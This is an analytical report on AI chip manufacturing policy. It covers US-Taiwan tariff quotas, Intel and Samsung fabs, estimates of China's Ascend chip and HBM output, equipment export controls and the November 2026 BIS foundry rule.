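Taiwan has started with $800 million of financing, and its officials say they will not rush into a second round. UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅* reports that a legislator complained at a parliamentary session on 4 December that neither the memorandum nor the later trade agreement had reached the legislature. Premier Cho Jung-tai replied that the government had to send the memorandum to the legislature but did not need its consent. The trade agreement, which the two sides reached in February, does need the legislature's review. It refers to the memorandum's promise of preferential chip tariffs, according to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan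 Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

### How building in America earns tariff relief

The memorandum gives Taiwanese chipmakers a duty-free quota based on the capacity they add in the United States. While a company is building a fab, it may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the fab is complete, the quota falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

Suppose a company builds a fab for 20,000 wafers a month.

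| Stage | Made in the new fab | Duty-free imports | Total without tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| After completion | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |

The total stays the same, so the fab's output replaces chips the company could previously import duty-free. After completion, the American fab supplies 40% of this total. Lutnick's stated goal is also 40%, but of Taiwan's whole chip production capacity, a far more ambitious target.

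The quota during construction depends on planned capacity, so a company could gain by announcing a large fab and building it slowly. The fact sheet limits this by restricting the quota to an "approved construction period", but it gives no maximum length for that period.

Imports above the quota would pay a reduced tariff. The American fact sheet does not give the rate, but Taiwan's Cabinet says it would be at most 15%, would not be added to other duties and would fall to match any lower rate given to another country, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. Taiwan is still negotiating which suppliers of materials and machinery the exemption would cover.

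Another difficulty is that most chips go from TSMC to assembly companies, often in Asia or Mexico, and enter the United States inside servers and phones. The importer may therefore be a server maker with no fab and no quota of its own. To make the scheme work, the government would have to trace the chips inside each product and decide who could use TSMC's allowance.

For now, the quotas exempt companies from a tariff that the US government has threatened for nearly two years and mostly not imposed, so chipmakers are responding to a threat. Lutnick said in September 2026 that chipmakers producing in America would pay nothing and that others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). But the government had not announced the broader chip tariffs by 26 November, The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* reported.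 That week it proposed new tariffs on 14 economies under a different law and exempted chips and servers from most of them, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge logic chips, and its 18A process, a 2nm-class technology, is already in production in Arizona. But it has struggled to find outside customers. Intel told investors in July 2025 that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, if it could not find a major customer for it.

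In August 2025 the US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders. It bought 433.3 million new shares, or about 10% of the company, at $20.47 each:

433.3 million × $20.47 ≈ $8.9 billion

The government funded its stake in Intel from existing programmes, with about $5.7 billion from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme to make chips for the military. Intel got the cash sooner and no longer had to meet the construction targets attached to its grant. The government agreed not to take a board seat and to vote with the board in most cases. It can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which discourages Intel from selling that business.

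The government's stake in Intel keeps a second source of advanced chips under American control, but it also creates a conflict of interest. The Treasury now benefits if Intel succeeds, while the government decides which of Intel's competitors pay tariffs and could press chip designers to order from Intel. Neither the government's money nor those orders would fix Intel's yields, though the orders would give its engineers more wafers to learn from.

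Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and later expanded the plan to $37 billion. It delayed installing equipment because it had too few customers. The Commerce Department cut its proposed grant from $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion when Samsung reduced its investment. The project recovered in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract, running to 2033, for Taylor to make its AI6 chip. The contract gives Samsung a reason to bring 2nm production to Texas, but it does not establish the company as a supplier of data-centre accelerators, because Tesla intends the chip mainly for cars and robots.

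### TSMC in Texas and Terafab

TSMC is also considering Texas. It has told officials there that a property tax reduction would be a factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

TSMC is also discussing Terafab, a giant chip complex planned by Elon Musk, but the two sides disagree about who would run it. Musk said in October 2026 that his companies would build and run the complex themselves and that TSMC might sublease part of it. Wei replied a week later that TSMC would have to run the fab, Asianet Newsable reports. His position makes sense because TSMC's main advantage is its process knowledge, which it would not want to hand to a customer that plans to manufacture chips itself.

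Morningstar analysts estimate that TSMC would have to triple its effective capacity to match Terafab's full planned scale. They left the project out of their forecasts because no one had reached an agreement. Musk's companies have never run an advanced fab, so Terafab's planned output should not count toward American capacity yet.

### Japan and Europe

Japan is subsidising both TSMC in Kumamoto and Rapidus, a domestic company founded in 2022. Rapidus licensed 2nm technology from IBM and aims for mass production in 2027. By July 2025, when it made its first working 2nm transistors in Hokkaido, the government had promised it about ¥1.7 trillion (some $11 billion), far more than its private shareholders had put in. Backing Rapidus is a bigger technical risk than the United States took with TSMC, which brought a process that already worked.

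The European Union's 2023 Chips Act aims for 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the EU's auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission expected only 11.7%. Intel cancelled its planned fabs in Magdeburg that year. TSMC's fab in Dresden, with up to €5 billion of German aid, will make chips at 12nm to 28nm, mostly for cars and industry. In September 2026 the Commission promoted a second Chips Act to companies in Taipei, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). For now, Europe has no comparable project for AI chips.

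### Forecasts and finished fabs

Forecasts of America's share of advanced chipmaking differ mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | American share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's 2025 proposal | 50% | Chips that Americans need |
| Lutnick's 2026 goal | 40% | Taiwan's chip production capacity |
| Forecast for 2030 reported by Hartware | About 30% | TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below |
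| Taiwan's economy minister, for 2030 | 15% | Combined Taiwanese and American capacity at 5nm and below |

The last two could both be right, because Taiwan already has many 5nm and 3nm fabs that the 30% forecast leaves out. But 30% by 2030 looks optimistic, because only the third Arizona fab has a published date for 2nm production, which is the end of the decade. Wei gave the same 30% figure in April 2025, but for when all the planned Arizona fabs were complete, and he didn't name a year.

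TSMC now makes nearly all its 2nm chips in Taiwan. Staffing could also slow the expansion. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK, and expects to need over 18,000. A forecast of around 15% for 2030 seems more believable than Lutnick's goals, but even that depends on TSMC and Intel finishing their fabs on time.

### Security against cost

The security argument for moving production is that an earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop shipments from Taiwan, and replacement fabs would take at least several years to build. In NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal*, Lutnick says the United States cannot rely on a place 9,000 miles away for chips essential to its defence. Some Taiwanese executives accept the need to spread production. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, called it politically right and said he did not think companies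 had a choice.

The higher cost of American wafers is a weak objection to making AI chips in the United States. If a 4nm wafer from Taiwan costs $20,000 and provides enough dies for 14 Blackwell accelerators, each accelerator contains about $1,430 worth of silicon. A 20% premium would add about $290 to a product that sells for $30,000 or more, which is less than 1% of its price. The premium matters more for cheap phones and other products with thin margins.

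A 25% tariff on a $30,000 accelerator would add $7,500, about 26 times the extra cost of making its dies in Arizona. This would give designers a strong reason to use American fabs, but they already want more capacity than TSMC has. Wei told customers at the groundbreaking that he had no more wafers to share with them, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*.

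Until more fabs and packaging plants open, a broad tariff would mainly make American data centres more expensive. Jonathan McHale of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, raised this objection in August 2026, iNews24 reported. Subsidies avoid this problem, but taxpayers pay for them. Additional subsidies would probably be best spent on packaging, because Arizona still depends on Taiwan for it.

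## How many AI chips China can make for itself, 2020 to 2026

TSMC's new fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto don't help Chinese AI chip designers, because US rules limit whom TSMC may serve there, just as they do in Taiwan. When foreign foundries refuse their orders, these designers have to turn to SMIC, the only Chinese company that makes 7nm chips in volume. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the resulting competition. SMIC's fabs, including those for older nodes, ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was raising its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

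Chip designers may not be able to get more wafers just by paying more. The state is expected to coordinate who gets China's additional advanced wafers, with Huawei first, followed by the designers Cambricon, T-Head (owned by Alibaba) and Moore Threads, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but it needs wafers that Huawei also wants for phones and accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

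Chinese foundries other than SMIC have so far added little capacity for making AI chips. Hua Hong, the second-largest, has mostly made chips on older nodes. Huawei is building its own fabs, and Patel and colleagues cited reports that these might outproduce SMIC by 2026. But in February 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* still described companies linked to Huawei as building pilot lines.

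### Printing fine patterns with older machines

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm instead of EUV's 13.5 nm. The best are immersion machines. They hold a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which focuses the light more sharply (Kwang and Lee, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

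The finest repeated lines that a machine can print in one exposure have a half-pitch of about

k × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. With k at 0.28 and an immersion lens's NA of 1.35, the half-pitch is

0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 would print a half-pitch of about 11 nm at the same k. The finest wires in a 7nm-class chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nm, which is too fine for an immersion machine to print in one exposure.

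The fab therefore builds up the pattern in stages, a method called multi-patterning. It can print every second line, etch those lines, and then print the missing ones. Or it can print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. Repeating the process leaves four walls for each original line. TSMC made its first 7nm chips with multi-patterning in 2018, so SMIC is using a proven method. But 5nm-class chips need more passes on more layers, and TSMC used EUV for those.

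Each pass takes machine time and adds etching, deposition and inspection. Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026) cites Korean estimates for memory fabs, which face the same problem, that the lithography equipment for 100,000 wafers a month costs 2.2 trillion won without EUV and 1.5 trillion with it. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three at TSMC for similar nodes (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

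Yield falls because the passes must line up to within a few nanometres and each step can introduce defects. If a process had 40 extra steps and each ruined 1% of the dies, only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of the otherwise good dies would survive.

### From the Entity List to N+3

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but it presumed denial only for license applications covering goods "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below. It would judge other applications case by case. An immersion lithography machine can make both 28nm and 7nm chips, so it is not uniquely required for either.

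In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on its second 7nm-class process, N+2. SMIC could now make such chips in volume, and Huawei had a 5G flagship phone again. SMIC used its next process, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which appeared in late 2025.

Epoch AI gives the density of SMIC's N+3 process as 113 million transistors per square millimetre. This is about halfway between WikiChip's estimates for TSMC's 7nm and 5nm processes, so neither label fits well. VnEconomy calls N+3 equivalent to 5nm, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) puts it in the 7nm class, and TrendForce (2025) compares it with TSMC's 6nm.

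| SMIC process | First major product | Similar TSMC density | TSMC production began | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | Phone, August 2023 | 7nm | 2018 | About five years |
| N+3 | Phone, late 2025 | 6nm | 2020 | About five years |
| N+4 | Probably the Ascend 970, late 2028 | 5nm | 2020 | About eight years |

The last lag would be shorter if Huawei used N+4 in a phone first. Density also overstates how advanced SMIC is, because its chips use more power than foreign ones of similar density. SemiAnalysis compared the Kirin 9030 Pro's performance with that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to Kwang and Lee. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools (Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*).

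### Capacity, yield and Ascend output

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes the most important figures, so outsiders estimate them from leaks, equipment purchases and memory supplies. One source in the table, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collects public estimates and adds projections. Another, ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, summarises a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans.

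| Quantity | Estimate | Source | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC capacity at 7nm and below | 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 | Patel and colleagues | Production model | September 2025 |
| Chinese output at 7nm and 5nm | Under 20,000 wafers a month | Nikkei, in Tom's Hardware | Unnamed sources | February 2026 |
| SMIC's 7nm yield | About 30% | Morgan Stanley, in VnEconomy | Bank's estimate | 2025 |
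| Yield of advanced chips made with DUV | About 40%, against a usual 80% | Hindustan Times | Industry insiders | December 2026 |
| Chinese AI chips, 2025 | 200,000 | US Commerce Department, in McGuire | Not explained | June 2025 |
| Ascend chips, 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | McGuire | Assumptions based on public estimates | December 2025 |
| Ascend chips, 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | Model of dies and memory | September 2025 |
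| Ascend chips, 2026 | 600,000 of the 910C; up to 1.6 million dies for all models | Bloomberg, in ComSoc Techblog | People familiar with the plan | September 2025 |
| Ascend chips, 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | Patel and colleagues | Chinese-made HBM only | September 2025 |
| Ascend chips, 2026 | 1 million (high case 2 million) | McGuire | Projection | December 2025 |
| Ascend chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI | Sum of all memory supplies | 2026 |

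The two capacity figures may differ because a fab can have machines it cannot use. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment before it could get the supporting tools, so some of that equipment might not form production lines in 2026. Even the higher figure is small next to TSMC's capacity. TSMC's newest node alone is set to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

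The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 may cover only chips made entirely in China, whereas Patel and colleagues included Ascends with dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. That is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, so McGuire may have confused the years.

The 2026 estimates disagree mostly about memory. Epoch AI's 1.5 million consists of

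- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Epoch AI's 240,000 is the only part comparable with the 250,000 to 300,000 of Patel and colleagues, and the two nearly agree.

A rough calculation supports the view that memory limits Huawei more than the supply of SMIC wafers does. Each Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 mm². A wafer holds about 143 such dies, of which 57 would work at a 40% yield. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would then need about 38,000 wafers a year, or 3,100 a month, before packaging losses. That is well below even Nikkei's figure for capacity.

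Huawei probably chose the smaller die because of yield. If SMIC can make the 400 mm² die at a 40% yield, the formula for random defects gives only about 22% for the 910C's 665 mm² die.

### Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's

A count of chips overstates Huawei's position because an Ascend does less work than a current Nvidia chip. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by the H100's. An Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 does 1,979 trillion, a ratio of 0.505. The older 910C has more silicon and a ratio of about 0.79. Huawei's 2026 output is then

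(1.07 million × 0.505) + (0.43 million × 0.79) ≈ 0.88 million

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. For 2025, McGuire assumes 4.5 million Nvidia chips and cites a report that four-fifths would be Blackwells. Counting each Blackwell as 2.3 H100s and every other chip as one gives about 9 million H100 equivalents. The next table uses these totals and counts unspecified Ascends as 910Cs and Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies as 800,000 910Cs.

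| Estimate | H100 equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2025 | 160,000 | 2% |
| McGuire, main case, 2025 | 320,000 | 3% |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 580,000 | 6% |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only, 2026 | 200,000 to 240,000 | 1% |
| Bloomberg, 2026 | 630,000 | 3% |
| McGuire, main case, 2026 | 650,000 | 3% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 880,000 | 4% |

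The 2025 chip counts for Huawei differ by a factor of four, but under all of them its computing power is at most about 6% of Nvidia's. Other Chinese designers add little. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese AI computing production, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

Huawei's chips probably fall further behind Nvidia's in actual use, because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia, even after Huawei had sent engineers to help. Huawei can best compensate by connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. A customer can get a powerful system this way, but all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would fill only about 130 SuperPoDs.

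### High-bandwidth memory

China relied on foreign HBM until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required licences for it. Companies had to comply by 31 December 2024. The rule covers stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. An HBM3 stack carries about 820 GB/s on roughly 120 mm², or about 7 GB/s per square millimetre, which is more than three times the limit.

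Huawei has relied partly on HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the deadline, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Some HBM also arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe distributors that shipped it to China attached to nonworking chips, and believe that this particular trade has stopped. Epoch AI bases its smuggling estimate on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the estimate highly speculative.

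China's main hope for a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest DRAM maker. Reports disagree on how far CXMT has got with HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* describes samples with yields of 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and speeds closer to those of the older HBM3. Freedom Bunker cites a Morgan Stanley note reporting that CXMT began mass production in November at a yield of about 40%. CXMT may have improved during the autumn, or the bank may be using "mass production" loosely.

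Low yields are unsurprising because every layer in a stack must work and bond correctly. If each layer had a 90% chance of doing so, an eight-layer stack would succeed 43% of the time and a twelve-layer stack 28%. CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has also been delayed from mid-2026 towards the end of the year. CXMT has a commercial reason not to hurry, since moving wafers to HBM leaves fewer to sell as ordinary memory, and its gross margin on its main business reached about 85% in the first half of 2026.

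Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage. The Ascend 950PR, with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, is for reading a user's prompt, which needs more arithmetic than memory traffic. The 950DT, with 4 TB/s, is for generating the answer. Huawei describes the memory in both chips as its own HBM, but Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the 950PR uses memory closer to the kind in phones. The shortage has pushed the 950DT's price above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to a Reuters report cited by Inc. Russia. That is close to the $40,000 Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, which does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic.

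Memory should matter less as CXMT expands. Using only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's computing output as follows:

- 2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 times as much usable HBM × 9 times as much computing per gigabyte ≈ 100

By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips would limit it almost as much as its memory supply does. Even if Chinese HBM production grows very rapidly, Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2030 output to reach only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

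### Equipment controls and the MATCH Act

The December 2024 rule also brought more foreign-made chipmaking tools under US law, including some that contain American-designed or American-made chips. But the United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies, expecting their governments to impose similar controls. Patel and colleagues found that those governments often followed six months later or not at all, which gave Chinese fabs time to stockpile tools. The Dutch and Japanese rules also did not stop buyers in other countries from sending machines on to China.

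The largest gap in the export controls was in lithography. The Netherlands restricted the best DUV machines in 2023, but ASML could still sell China an older immersion model, the NXT:1980, which can make 7nm-class chips. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

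The proposed MATCH Act would cover immersion machines generally. Under the Senate version, which Zhang (2026) describes in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, Washington would have 150 days, extendable by 90, to persuade allies to adopt similar controls. If that failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign suppliers itself. Repairs and software updates at designated Chinese fabs would need licences, which the department would normally refuse.

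A ban on sales would work slowly. Korean estimates cited by Freedom Bunker suggest that 50 to 100 immersion machines in Chinese fabs are idle or underused, and that China would not run short until about 2029. A ban on servicing could reduce yields within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch government opposes both bans as an intrusion on its sovereignty. A pseudonymous lithography engineer in the Hindustan Times also warned that, under a servicing ban, a Chinese toolmaker could hire ASML's local staff, take over the machines and learn from them.

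### China's own lithography machines

Chinese toolmakers are strong in several parts of the chipmaking process, but not in lithography. The bank Nomura estimates that China makes 80% to 90% of its own stripping tools and 50% to 60% of its etching tools, but only 1% to 2% of its lithography machines, according to Freedom Bunker.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the most established Chinese lithography company, showed new machines in November 2026. iXBT's *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026) describes them as dry machines, which work without the layer of water used in immersion machines and use longer wavelengths than SMIC needs for 7nm. SMEE reportedly introduced an immersion machine for 28nm chips in 2023, but Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* found no evidence that any chipmaker had adopted it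 for mass production.

A newer company, Shanghai Aishengna, may be further ahead. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing immersion machines for limited commercial use. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) identified the company as the manufacturer and noted that Chinese suppliers had less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive film such machines need. In September an analyst at UBS still expected mass production to take two to five years. The July report and the UBS forecast could both be accurate, since a few machines could be in use at a friendly customer years before a fleet runs all day at 7nm.

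EUV is further off. Langdao Silex, a start-up, has shown a light source that it rates at over 15 watts, and it expects to take another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light sources in early versions of ASML's NXE:3400 produced 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for high-volume production. A complete machine also needs mirrors, stages and years of testing in a fab. Nomura assumes that no Chinese fab will have a complete machine before the end of 2030.

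Huawei hopes to get round the problem by stacking layers of logic. Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026) reports that the company expects to match the performance of 1.4nm chips by 2031. Most of the bonding tools it needs are free of export controls, but achieving good yields is harder. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies worked, only about 1% of stacks of two untested 800 mm² AI dies made on the same process would work. Huawei plans to start with phones and does not expect a stacked Ascend chip until 2030.

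### Whether the controls slow China down or speed it up

McGuire sees Huawei's small output as evidence that the controls work. Patel and colleagues estimate the effect most directly. They say that with enough HBM for all its logic dies, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that equipment controls make large-scale production more expensive, and that poor software would remain an obstacle anyway.

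The opposing argument is that once a Chinese fab loses access to American machines, its local suppliers get both the revenue and the practice. Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Roger Dassen, chief financial officer of ASML, which would lose sales under the MATCH Act, argues that the act would speed up this shift. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) likewise links the controls to faster Chinese chip production. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites observers who think the shift to domestic chips will continue whether Washington tightens or loosens its rules.

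The controls have probably both cut the number of AI chips China can make now and given its toolmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. The evidence usually offered does not settle whether those toolmakers will catch up soon enough to outweigh the lost production. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. But Beijing has pushed companies towards domestic chips, and Xu admits that Huawei cannot meet demand at home. The growth in local tool sales is also ambiguous, because China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2019.

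Huawei's output in 2027 would be better evidence of the controls' effect, because by then it should have used up most of its stockpiled foreign dies and memory. If production kept growing with SMIC's wafers and CXMT's HBM, the controls would be limiting Huawei less. If production fell towards the few hundred thousand chips that Chinese HBM could support in 2026, that would mean the stockpiles had been hiding the controls' effect.

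Testing the incentive argument would require comparing restricted and unrestricted tools of similar difficulty to see whether Chinese suppliers progressed faster in the restricted ones. Nomura's figures don't allow this comparison because lithography is both the most restricted category and the hardest to master. The share of Chinese tools on SMIC's 7nm lines would be more informative than their share of all sales, most of which may be for easier work. A Chinese immersion machine in regular use on one of those lines before 2029 would be the strongest sign yet that the controls had sped up China's replacement of the foreign tools they restrict.

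## The rule that closed most foundry access for Chinese designers, November 2026

Some Chinese designers could use foundries other than SMIC, so they did not have to compete for its wafers. TSMC's 7nm process was still open to some AI chip designers in China until November 2026, according to an unnamed source cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Samsung made Kunlun accelerators for the search company Baidu and also worked for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On 19 November a new American rule removed the main way Chinese designers could use advanced foundries without a licence. The Financial Times reported the same day that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

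### What was still possible

Reuters could not verify how TSMC's Chinese customers had kept their 7nm access. BIS's letter of November 2024, which did not bind Samsung, already required TSMC to get a licence before sending 7nm AI accelerators to China. The customers may have had licences or taken delivery outside China. Or they may have ordered chips that TSMC did not class as accelerators, such as processors for self-driving cars, which do much the same arithmetic.

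Older nodes need no such explanation. A Chinese designer could have TSMC make an AI chip at 12nm or 16nm if its performance was below the 2023 limits and an approved packaging company attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's V100 of 2017, a 12nm chip from TSMC, is a good example of what would have qualified. It has 21 billion transistors on a die of 815 mm² and does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

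TPP = 125 × 16 = 2,000

performance density = 2,000 ÷ 815 ≈ 2.5

A chip with these figures falls under neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b. A Chinese designer could therefore have had a chip like the V100 made in Taiwan and shipped home without a licence, although matching the rated performance of one H100 would have taken about eight of them.

### Who can still use a transistor count

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Most of it concerns data centres abroad. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but covers the same chips as before. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced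 AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Foundries must still presume that any advanced-node logic chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip, as they have since January 2025. But neither the foundry nor an approved OSAT can now overcome the presumption with a transistor count if the designer is located in, or has an ultimate parent headquartered in, either

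- a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China, or
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

These designers' chips can avoid the presumption only if the designer is itself approved or authorized. Chinese companies cannot be either.

National Law Review (2026) advises foundries to check every customer's location and ultimate parent separately, because either can be enough to bar the customer from relying on a transistor count. For example, a designer headquartered in Taiwan with a Malaysian parent can no longer rely on one. It can still be authorized, because a foreign parent prevents authorization only if it is in Macau or a D:5 country.

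Designers outside the listed countries, and without a parent company there, can still use a chip's transistor count to overcome the presumption. A French or South Korean designer, for example, can have its packaging company confirm that the count is low enough. Some press reports left out this option. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes a new requirement for anyone designing chips at 16nm or below to get documents from an approved designer, but the presumption has covered all such chips since January 2025.

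### A licence that depends on the designer

The rule also requires foundries and OSATs to get a licence before sending a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized.

Suppose TSMC makes a 16nm chip for a Thai start-up and sends it to a packaging plant in Taiwan. TSMC must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, but that alone would not stop the shipment, because Taiwan is not a destination that requires a licence and the start-up is not Chinese. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and formally repealed it in November. Without the new requirement, the presumption would have had little effect on designers outside China until their chips were on the way to a controlled country.

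According to Holland & Knight, BIS also now states that an older control on chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China has always covered chips that a Chinese company buys indirectly, even if someone else receives them. BIS wants companies that read the control more narrowly to report their own violations. A foundry may therefore have to review past orders as well as new ones.

A licence requirement is not a ban, and much depends on how BIS judges applications. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the policies for chips that need a licence because of their destination or the customer's headquarters:

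- For China, Macau and other D:5 countries, BIS presumes denial, except that it considers certain lower-performance items for China and Macau case by case.
- For D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, it presumes approval.

BIS also decides case by case for the five newly listed countries. It considers how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review. If BIS treats the new designer-based licences the same way, a designer in Central Asia should have a much better chance of approval than one in Shanghai, although neither can use a transistor count any more.

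AI chips shipped to the five countries now also need a licence, whoever designed them, unless the recipient or its parent company is American and the supplier files monthly reports. This could have interfered with chip packaging, a large industry in both Malaysia and Singapore, but BIS kept a licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing that should allow at least some of these shipments to continue.

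### How the rule treats five designers

The last column of the table covers only the licence that depends on the designer. A chip may still need a licence because of its destination or buyer.

| Designer | Can its datasheet clear a chip? | Can a transistor count clear a chip? | Does a 3A090.a chip need a licence because of its designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, but Nvidia does not need one | No |
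| Taiwanese company not on the approved list | Yes, if authorized | Yes | No, if authorized |
| Israeli start-up without approved status | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Chinese phone maker | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group | No | No | Yes |

Nvidia is an approved designer, so the foundry provisions barely affect it. TSMC can send Blackwell dies for packaging as before. The licence requirement for finished chips going to data centres in Malaysia or Singapore is more likely to affect Nvidia.

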